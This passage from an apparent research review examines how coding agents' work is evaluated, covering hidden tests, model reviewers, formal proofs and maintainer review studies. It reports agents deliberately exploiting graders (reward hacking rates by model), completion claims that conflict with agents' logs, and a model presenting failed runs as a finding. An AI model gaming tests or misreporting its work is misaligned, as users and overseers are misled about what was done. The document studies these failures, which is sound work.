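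This count includes only reports that conflicted with what the builder had already done or seen, so failure on the unseen cases wasn't enough. Of the 23 completion claims for agents built from nothing, 17 had no such conflict. But only three of the 50 runs scored above 50 on the unseen cases, so at least 14 of those 17 claims were about agents that scored 50 or less. The builders may have believed these claims, but a user who relied on them would have been misled.

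In the remaining ten tasks, builders added features to existing agents. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered anything, the finished agent itself reported outcomes that conflicted with its logs or files.

The individual scores are uncertain. A model graded most of the work, and most pairings of builder and task had only one run. When the researchers repeated some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 on the same task. The main comparison didn't include any Claude model or GPT-6 as a builder.

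### How often agents exploit tests on purpose

*Building to the Test* describes agents that passed fair tests by making the tested behaviour work, but in the wrong place. Deliberate exploitation is a different problem, in which the agent passes without doing the work. It takes several forms, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that researchers shouldn't pool them into one rate.

Desai and colleagues found at least an attempt in 13.8% of the runs on their very large projects. The share of runs that submitted such work was 26% for GPT-5.5, 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

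*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models, now mostly old, on shorter tasks that they could have solved honestly. Rates of reward hacking ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same original training as R1-Zero but much less reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause, though the two models' later training also differed in other ways. Some models with rates near zero had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks.

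Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, compared models' benchmark scores in a standard harness and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 91.2% to 82.0%, while GPT models generally had smaller drops. On SWE-Bench Pro, Cursor's Composer 2.5 had the largest drop, which Cursor attributes to the model's access to known fixes. Cursor has little reason to invent a result that reflects badly on its own model. But the stricter harness may also block some legitimate work, so the drops could overstate the problem.

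Claude models appear to cheat very little in the results from Desai and colleagues and much more in Cursor's. The two studies tested different versions of the models and measured different behaviour. Desai and colleagues measured attempts to defeat a grader, while Cursor measured looking up published fixes. A model may often look up fixes but hardly ever try to defeat a grader.

### Using visible tests without letting them define the job

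Agents still do better with some visible tests than with none. When Wang and colleagues gave builders no examples, all three attempts at a PDF translator scored zero on unseen cases. With two examples, the average score was 34.3. For an agent that makes slides, the average rose from 4.2 to 33.5. Two further examples did not improve the translator and seemed to lower the slide agent's score, though three attempts per condition are too few to be sure.

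Desai and colleagues give another reason to show agents some tests. On a long project, an agent without feedback needs instructions that spell out every detail the grader will check. Most of their tasks therefore give agents visible checks to work with and use stricter hidden ones for scoring.

Hidden tests are still necessary because more rounds of feedback can't fix a fault that no visible test reveals. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test, including security tests, failed hidden tests. In one setup, all 55 programs passed the visible tests, so the model revised none of them, but five failed the hidden tests.

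Hidden tests are most useful when they combine features that the request already describes, as in the SQL task. If an agent produces several versions, they should also be compared on cases the agent didn't use to write them. Otherwise the choice may favour the version that best fits the visible tests, as happened with the C compiler.

It also helps to test the work the way the customer will use it. If Ma and colleagues had tested every library in their own demo page, a library without sorting would have failed the sorting tests. They did this only for the runs that had no suitable demo. Most of those libraries needed extra code to connect them to the page, up to 382 lines, because each agent had organised its library differently. A customer who wants to test this way should specify in advance how other code will call the library.

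Ablation is an easy way to check work that already passes its tests. On the booking page, a developer could disable `saveBooking` and run the tests again. If they all still pass, either the page doesn't use that function or the tests don't check whether it works. Either way, the passing tests aren't evidence that `saveBooking` works.

Removing known opportunities for deliberate exploitation works well. Thaman reduced the exploitation rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The models solved as many tasks as before. This wouldn't have prevented the unused libraries, because those agents hadn't exploited anything.

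Instructions are less dependable. The warning in the Microsoft experiment didn't stop GPT-5.5, and Wang and colleagues saw only modest gains when they told builders to also test on extra cases they invented themselves. The translator's average rose from 39.2 to 48.9 and the slide maker's from 29.6 to 31.2, both within the normal variation between attempts. Testing on extra cases may still be a sound idea. *OWE-Bench* examines the seven tasks in which visible scores were the poorest predictors of hidden ones, and in five of them the main failure was that the agent never tested its work on cases like the hidden ones.

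## Checking the code: agents' own tests, reviewing models and formal proofs

Most users have no hidden tests for the work they request, so it would help if a model could check the code. An agent can test its own code, another model can review it, or a model can prove that the code has some property.

### Tests that share the agent's mistake

An agent's own tests can catch mistakes in its code, but they tend to miss a misread request because the agent bases them on the same misreading. Suppose a company asks for its meeting rooms to be bookable "until Friday", meaning to include Friday, but the agent takes this to exclude it. The agent writes code that rejects Friday bookings and a test that checks for the rejection, so the test passes even though the code is wrong.

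An agent can also run its new code and copy the output into the test as the expected answer. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt for an agent to audit its own patch. The prompt describes this copying as the most common way for a wrong patch to survive review, and tells the agent to work out the right answer from the issue's text before looking at the patch's output. This prevents the copying, but the agent may still misread the issue.

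Cuadron and Gupta examined 55,487 submissions from their twenty-request chains and found that agents had run tests before 97% of them. Submissions that followed a passing run failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Since 59% of the failures followed a passing run, submissions without one must have failed about 9% of the time. A passing run is therefore very weak evidence that a submission is correct.

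The agents' testing may still have been useful. The agents presumably fixed many faults that their tests revealed, and those faults don't appear in the count. The remaining failures are mostly ones the tests couldn't detect.

Among 300 failed and 300 accepted submissions from earlier runs, agents had written new tests before 22% of the failures and 10% of the successes. Hard requests probably lead to both more testing and more mistakes, since writing tests is unlikely to cause mistakes. In at least 43 of the 300 failures (14%), the agent submitted its work even though a test was still failing when the agent last mentioned it in its output, and the same test later failed in grading.

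### Submitting a patch and solving the task

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) compares how often agents submit a patch with how often the patch is right. The study covers 1,750 runs on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 1,000 of these runs, each of four models attempted every task five times. The other 750 tested extra instructions.

| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that passed the hidden tests | Tasks with five submissions and no pass (of 50) |
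|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

All four are older models, so the rates say little about current ones. But the table shows how misleading it would be to judge agents by whether they finish. GPT-5 submitted most often and Gemini least often, yet Gemini solved at least as many tasks. (Its six-point lead could be chance.)

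Mehta uses the term "silent semantic failure" for a task on which a model submits a patch in all five runs and none passes. In one such task, the astronomy library Astropy converts a certain kind of array to another type when a user adds it to a table, and the fix is to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning about it. A test based on the same misunderstanding would check for the warning and pass. Running the agent again and comparing the answers wouldn't reveal the error either, because all five runs made the same mistake.

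Mehta argues that agents generally repeat the same wrong fix, noting that failed patches for the same task resemble one another far more than patches for different tasks do. This comparison is weak because any two patches for the same task are likely to edit the same code. GPT-5's failed patches on these tasks were no more alike than its patches in general. Their textual similarity averaged 0.27, compared with 0.29 for its patches across all tasks, on what appears to be the same measure.

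On nearly every task, either all five runs passed or none did, which is better evidence. Unfair tests could produce the same pattern, though. Eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model in any run, and Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified as overspecified.

Mehta also had GPT-5 write a failing test before it edited any code. The agent can't copy the expected result from its new code when it writes the test first, but the test still depends on its reading of the issue. The share of runs that passed went from 44.4% to 44.0%, rising in three projects and falling in two. The experiment's 50 tasks are too few to rule out a small benefit.

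In another experiment, Mehta fixed the bug before giving the agent the original bug report. The right response was to change nothing, and an agent could have discovered this by trying to reproduce the bug. Each model edited the working code in 60% to 90% of its runs. The experiment used only ten tasks, but it suggests that agents sometimes make a change because someone asked for one, even when the code doesn't need it.

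### Measuring tests with planted faults

Mutation testing measures the quality of tests by planting faults in a program and checking whether the tests detect them. *JUGE* (2021), which presents a system for comparing tools that write tests, describes the method. A mutation tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another, to produce a faulty copy called a mutant. If any test fails on the mutant, the tests have "killed" it. The mutation score is the fraction of mutants killed.

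For example, the booking page should reject a new booking if it starts before an existing one ends *and* ends after the existing one starts. Mutant A changes "starts before" to "starts before or exactly when". Mutant B drops the second condition. Suppose someone has already booked the room from 10:00 to 11:00.

| New booking in the test | Correct program | Mutant A | Mutant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:30 to 11:30 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
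| 11:00 to 12:00 | Accepts | Rejects (killed) | Accepts |
| 8:00 to 9:00 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects (killed) |

The first test runs the whole rule but kills neither mutant, so its mutation score is 0%. Adding the second test raises the score to 50%, and adding the third raises it to 100%.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 165 command-line programs from ProgramBench. An agent received a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words long, and had to write a complete set of tests without seeing the program. The researchers ran those tests on the real program, discarded any that failed, and ran the rest on an average of 74 mutants, each of which violated one requirement. Separately, they had the same models build each program from its specification, then ran the reference tests on the result.

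| Model | Mutants killed | Model's tests that pass on the real program | Reference tests that the model's own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

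The programs the models built passed 82% of the reference tests on average, but no model's own tests killed as many as 60% of the mutants. The tests were mostly valid but too easy to pass. For example, ast-grep, a program that searches code for patterns, should accept several files at once, and one mutant ignores the second file. Claude Opus 5 killed this mutant with a two-file test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested only one file and missed it. Another mutant produces a script for the wrong command shell. Claude's test requested the right script but checked only that the output was long and mentioned certain commands, so the mutant survived.

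The main problem seems to be that the tests cover too few cases, rather than uncertainty about the specification. When GPT-5.6 Sol could also run the real program, the share of its tests that were valid rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely moved, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Its test suites were about 80% smaller than the reference suites, and a higher effort setting raised its mutation score to 46.5%.

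Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they cannot verify. The comparison behind this is loose because the two percentages measure different things. The researchers designed the mutants to be hard to notice, and 73% of them fail exactly one reference test out of the 679 that a typical program has. Many ordinary bugs would be easier to catch. The reference tests catch every mutant only because the researchers dropped the mutants that the intended reference test missed. Nobody has measured how an independent test suite by a skilled human tester would score, so we don't know whether 55% is poor by human standards.

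The benchmark is also easier than ordinary use because it gives the agent 5,600 words of requirements, which few users would write. On 30 programs, replacing the specification with the developers' own documentation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score from 25.5% to 4.0%.

A test can also fail because the test itself is wrong. Cuadron and Gupta had four models write tests from a request's specification alone, and only 30% to 56% of the resulting suites passed on the developers' correct code. This is compatible with the high validity rates in the table, because one wrong test makes a whole suite fail. When an agent's test fails, someone still has to check whether the code or the test is wrong.

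### Asking another model to review the code

A second model may interpret the request differently and so catch a mistake that the first one built into its tests. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 finished implementations. Half were wrong implementations from the chains, 109 from each of the ten models, and each was paired with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. The reviewers weren't told who had written the code, and they could run it and write tests before deciding whether to accept it.

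The reviewing models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Seven reviewers, including all four Claude models, were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code.

Neither error rate is informative alone, because a reviewer can catch every mistake by rejecting everything. Youden's J combines the two:

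J = (share of wrong code rejected) + (share of correct code accepted) − 1

A perfect reviewer has a J of 1. A reviewer that rejects everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and so does one that accepts everything or decides at random. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 23.0% of the wrong code and accepted 92.2% of the correct code, so its J was 0.15, the highest of the ten. GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6% of the wrong code but accepted only 41.6% of the correct code, so it rejected both at almost the same rate and its J was 0.01.

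In real use, most submissions are correct, so false alarms matter more. Suppose 86 of 1,000 submissions are wrong, about the rate in the chains. GPT-6 Astra would catch 51 of them but also reject 534 correct ones. Claude Opus 5.5 would catch 20 and reject 71 correct ones. Even with Claude, more than three-quarters of the rejections would be mistaken.

The strict reviewers, the GPT models, each accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code, compared with 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected fewer of their own correct implementations, so they seem to favour solutions that match their own interpretation of the request, whether or not it is right. A team that wants an independent opinion should avoid using the same model as author and reviewer, although changing models is clearly not enough.

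The experiment was hard for the reviewers. Agents had submitted all the wrong code as finished, usually after testing it. In about a quarter of the failures in the chains, the new feature worked and only earlier behaviour broke, and a reviewer judging a single request might have no reason to check for that. Some of the hidden tests were also unfair. These difficulties may account for part of the low scores, but they don't explain why strict reviewers rejected so much correct code.

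Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, got better results on a different kind of mistake. They collected 90 agent-written patches for Django that had passed the original SWE-bench tests. According to the strengthened tests from *SWE-ABS* and a manual recheck, 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and could again run code and write tests.

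Raising effort from low to high cut the share of wrong patches accepted from 67% to 45% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 78% to 51% for the smaller Haiku 5.5. Over all 810 reviews, the models rejected 205 of 495 wrong patches (41%) and 27 of 315 correct ones (9%), which gives a J of about 0.33. That is twice the best score in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment. Reviewers in both experiments could run code, so that can't explain the difference. The mistakes here may have been easier to find, and the models probably know Django better than most of the small projects in the chains.

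The labels are a serious weakness because, for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the issue may not require the behaviour that the failing test checks. A reviewer who accepted one of those patches may have been right. Without them, the study no longer confirms that higher effort helps, though the remaining 23 patches are too few to detect anything but a large effect. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose product uses this kind of review, but the results do little to promote it, since every setting accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches.

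Such a reviewer can still be useful, because a developer can check a specific complaint quickly. A review by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about nine cents, and most of the rejections named the defect that the failing test had found. However, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the three reviewing models, classified the rejections, and no person checked their classifications. An acceptance is much less useful, because it usually means only that the reviewer found nothing.

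Giving a reviewing model better evidence may help more than using a better model. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) gave a weak model the results of official tests along with records of agents' work, and the model could then separate real defects from false alarms. This result is an upper limit, since a user who had the official test results would hardly need a reviewer. But it suggests that reviewers have more trouble producing a good check than interpreting one.

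Another approach tries to keep the reviewer from adopting the author's reading of the issue. *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026) proposes a system that infers what problem a patch was meant to solve from the patch and the record of the agent's work, without seeing the issue. The system then compares the inferred problem with the issue. In the Astropy example, it might infer that the problem was a missing warning, while the issue is about the conversion itself. The record could still steer the system towards the author's reading.

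### Proofs that a computer can check

A proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody chose to test. In formal verification, someone states a property of a program in a mathematical language and writes a proof that the program has it. A small program called a proof checker then verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense.

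For the booking page, the property might be that no two stored bookings for the same room overlap. A proof would cover every possible sequence of bookings, whereas tests would try only some. But the page could still be wrong even if the proof is valid. A page that rejects every booking has this property. A page that saves every end time an hour too early, like the one in the earlier example, could have it too, because the stored bookings would never overlap even when the actual meetings do.

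Until recently, proofs like this took experts years for a single system. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that searches for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of generated inputs. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) disagree about the size of the result, which Keles puts at a billion lines. No person could read it all at either size, so the work depends on the proof checker.

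According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that call the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). This is a far stronger guarantee than trying millions of inputs without a crash. But a library that opens images could show the wrong picture every time and still meet this guarantee, and the proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach.

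They also describe the compiled code running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, which need different compiled code. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete x86 Linux program, which Leip believes is the first of its kind. A proof about the compiled program doesn't require trusting the compiler, but it still relies on an accurate model of the processor.

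When a model translates source code into a proof language and reasons about the translation, any difference between the translation and the code is another possible source of error. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 do this for one of Anthropic's software packages. It led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a formal verification company, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

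It therefore matters who chooses the property. Almost everyone wants a library not to crash, and one can state that requirement without knowing what the library is for, so it was practical to prove it for 123 libraries. To prove that each library gives the right answers, someone would have to specify those answers separately for each one. If the agent writes the specification from its own reading of the request, a checked proof can contain the same misreading as the code, just as the test for Friday bookings did.

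## Expert review of code that passed its tests

Tests and proofs check what code does, and a project's maintainers also care how easy the code is to review and change. Suppose an agent adds weekly bookings to the meeting-room page, and they work in every case. However, the agent copied the rule against overlapping bookings into a new file instead of calling the existing code, and it reformatted thirty files unrelated to the request. If the company later wants ten minutes between meetings, a developer may update the original rule but miss the copy, leaving weekly bookings on the old rule. Anyone reviewing the patch also has to find the real change among thirty reformatted files.

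A patch is mergeable if a maintainer would accept it into the project's main code without asking for more work. The maintainer considers whether the patch works, whether it changes only what it needs to, whether it follows the project's conventions, and how easily other people can change the code later.

### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass the SWE-bench Verified tests. It recruited four active maintainers of projects in the benchmark, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The pull requests came from five models, the oldest a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

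The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would. They either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They ignored missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 32 of them (about 68%). To account for these rejections, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%, meaning that its patches were accepted half as often as the human-written ones. The test scores need no adjustment because every human-written patch passes the tests.

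Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The averages behind these gaps follow from a little algebra. If T is the share of attempts that pass the tests and M is the share that maintainers accept, then

T − M = 34.9 and T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

which gives an M of about 23% and a T of about 58%. Maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Dividing 39 by 68 gives 57%, so even after the adjustment more than 40% of the passing patches fell short. METR's own summary is "roughly half".

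The division assumes that maintainers sometimes reject a good patch but never accept a bad one. If they also accepted one in ten bad patches, only about 50% of the passing patches would be good.

The standard error of 2.7 also leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is based on 47 patches. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some human patches, since these were already in their projects. That would have raised the baseline and exaggerated the gap. Ignoring missing tests, on the other hand, favoured the agents. None of this comes close to eliminating the gap, but there isn't enough evidence to give its size as precisely as 24.2 points.

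### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because they didn't resolve the issue, or resolved it but broke something else. These are false passes, like the ones that audits of the benchmark's tests found. Maintainers rejected other patches that worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model, which the test scores don't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude 4 Opus hardly improved on its predecessor's acceptance rate, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Claude models.

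Maintainers rejected a third of the human-written patches that their own projects had once merged, so they may have been too strict about details. To check this, METR also asked how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. The human patches averaged about 90%, and around 85% of them reached at least 80%, so most of the rejected ones needed only small changes. Even when METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the models' scores were only about half their test scores, so strictness about details can't explain the gap.

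The gap varied a lot by project, from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. One person judged all the pytest patches, and another judged all the Sphinx patches. Pytest's larger gap may reflect higher project standards or a stricter reviewer, and it is impossible to tell which from the data.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one the maintainers would reject. To check this assumption, it showed maintainers 31 such patches for 27 issues, and they would have accepted a patch for only one issue. This is surprisingly low given how many tasks in Verified have unfair tests. But METR didn't select the patches at random, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of nearly one in five.

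METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

### Does acceptance improve more slowly?

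Maintainers also accepted code from later models more often, but the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year less than the test score. If this trend were reliable, benchmarks would be overstating how fast models are improving as well as how capable they are.

The evidence for this difference is weak, and METR calls the finding only suggestive. The standard error is 5.5 points a year, so the difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. The estimate is based on five models. When METR kept only those that were the best available at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction.

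METR also qualifies the main gap because each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor reads the maintainer's comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The patches applied to old versions of the projects, where the usual automated checks no longer ran, so maintainers saw neither test results nor style warnings. METR told them only that the patches had passed. In a live project, an agent could run those checks and fix the problems they found before a person reviewed the patch.

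The newest model in the study is more than a year old, and all five models ran in the same basic harness. A current agent might do much better, so METR's percentages are not a sound basis for discounting the scores of today's models.

### An earlier comparison, and a trial of speed

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 had described a similar study on harder work. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, which had taken their maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The original human changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions in full and found none they could merge without changes.

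Only four of the 15 submissions had passed the tests, so the finding that none was mergeable is weaker evidence than it sounds. If half of all passing submissions were mergeable, a sample of four would still include no mergeable ones about one time in 16. The reasons for rejection are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one was functionally wrong despite passing. The agent's work was still useful, though incomplete. The reviewers guessed that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each submission, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken to do the whole task.

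Missing tests alone would have been enough to reject all four, but in its later study METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests. The two acceptance rates therefore can't show whether agents improved between the two studies.

Those 18 issues came from METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. METR thinks the gap between passing tests and satisfying a maintainer makes that result slightly less surprising.

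The slowdown may no longer hold. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported a second trial in which returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. METR considers these data unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, which probably biases the estimated speedup downwards. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, so nobody could say how long any one task took. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before. In May, METR (2026) turned to a survey that asks separately about people's speed and the value of their work, but warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

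### Grading a model like an employee

Some work has no tests to pass. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing a chart or planning a research project, and grades the results by hand against a rubric of what it would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could delegate the task to the model.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, at 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye consider 65% a failed task, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these submissions if a person had made it. The score also doesn't mean that two-thirds of the job is done, since the models may have earned their points on the easier rubric items.

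An expert can catch failures that a test would probably miss. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Because the experiment ran to completion and produced results, a reviewer would have to know what a sensible result looks like to see the problem.

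*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) extended the series to newer models in November. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher.

"None on any task" needs a qualification because Epoch had already dropped a simple charting task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a benchmark removes tasks once models can do them, no model will meet the standard on the remaining tasks, however good models get.

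The tasks also come from one organisation, and many of them aren't programming. Models generally did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work, and in November two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. But the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be more worrying for coding agents, because an agent that can't tell why the human version is better will have trouble improving its own.

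### Turning a maintainer's judgment into a rubric

Hand grading is slow and must be repeated for each new model. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to record maintainers' judgments once and apply them automatically. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, along with the criteria a patch must meet. Each task took over 40 hours to create.

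Some criteria are blockers, meaning the maintainer would refuse a patch that failed them. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score is a weighted total of the rubric items it satisfies, including minor ones such as readability.

The blockers affect the final figures far more than the minor items do. On the full set, Cognition reported a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 5. The patches that passed must therefore have averaged about 93%, and nearly all the lost points came from patches that failed a blocker. Since blockers include correctness, a low score can reflect code that doesn't work as well as code that is poorly written.

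Lu and colleagues give an example where expert review caught a problem that tests could not. The task, in a C++ project, was to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning the program prints. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest straight to the standard error stream. The output is identical, so no test of behaviour could catch this. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker.

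Under FrontierCode's rules, the patch scores zero, the same as a patch that doesn't compile. Whether that is fair is debatable. The request said to use the function for every warning, and the point of such a function is that a later change needs only one edit. But another maintainer might have accepted the patch with a comment, or fixed the lines in a minute.

The grading methods address several weaknesses of ordinary hidden tests. If an agent chooses a different function name than the tests use, a language model adapts the tests or the code until they work together. Like Aggarwal and Hu's regrading, this risks loosening a test too far. Other checks limit which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may change, which would have caught the thirty reformatted files on the booking page. For qualities such as readability, a language model scores the patch against the maintainer's written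 criterion.

FrontierCode also grades the agent's own tests by running them on the original code, where they must fail. This rules out tests that would pass whatever the agent did, but not tests based on a misreading. In the Astropy example, a test for the mistaken warning would have failed on the old code and so met this requirement.

Before release, each task's author looked for gaps by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, then writing a correct but unusual one to see whether the rubric would reject it. A researcher at Cognition reviewed every task.

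Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at launch, scored 13.4% on "Diamond", the hardest 50 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100, and 51.8% on all 150. Because the sets are nested, these figures imply scores of about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50.

| FrontierCode tasks | Claude Opus 4.8's average score |
|---|---|
| Hardest 50 | 13.4% |
| Middle 50 | about 55% |
| Easiest 50 | about 87% |

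Agents in June 2026 therefore looked either hopeless or rather good at writing mergeable code, depending on which tasks one quotes. The low score was also surpassed the day after Cognition's announcement, when Anthropic reported 29.3% on Diamond for Claude Fable 5, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*.

Outsiders can do little to check any of this. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which is a sensible way to prevent contamination but stops researchers from auditing FrontierCode as they did SWE-bench. Lu and colleagues also state their main accuracy claim inconsistently. In one place they report a false-positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, and in another they report 81% fewer misclassifications of both kinds than "other leading benchmarks".

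Latent Space, a newsletter whose co-host helped Cognition with the project, noted early questions about how much the scores vary and whether others could reproduce them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* marks the benchmark "Not enough info" and takes its results from Cognition's own leaderboard. The 1.1 revision gives zero to any run that used the internet to look up a solution, and Cognition has since moved to version 2.0. Cognition deserves some credit for these corrections and for warning, when it published Sonnet 5's score, that the rankings might shift. But a vendor's private benchmark is more useful for raising doubts about test scores than for deciding which agent writes the best code.

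### Whose standard, and for how long

A rubric makes grading consistent by applying one maintainer's opinion throughout, but it is still unclear how much maintainers' opinions differ. In METR's study, one of two maintainers reviewed each scikit-learn patch, and the other projects had only one reviewer each, so no patch received two independent reviews. The maintainers rejected 32% of the human patches, which could reflect differences in taste, standards that had risen since the original merge, or the missing automated checks. A second maintainer's review of the same patches would have helped distinguish these explanations, but it would have taken more expert time.

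METR points out that open-source projects could change their standards for accepting code as agents write and review more of it. Duplicated code is a problem mainly because a person will forget one of the copies, so it would matter less if an agent reliably found them all. Long functions may also be less of a problem for a reader who can hold the whole file in view.

METR doubts that standards for documentation, tests and tidy structure will become much less important, since these become more useful as a project grows. The broken decorators in the cleo chain somewhat support this view, because a line of documentation might have prevented the damage.

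## What agents report about their own work

Evaluators use hidden tests, browser checks and maintainer reviews to assess an agent's code. The accuracy of the agent's accompanying message is a separate question. Suppose the company asks for a feature that cancels meeting-room bookings and emails everyone invited.

| | Accurate report | Inaccurate report |
|---|---|---|
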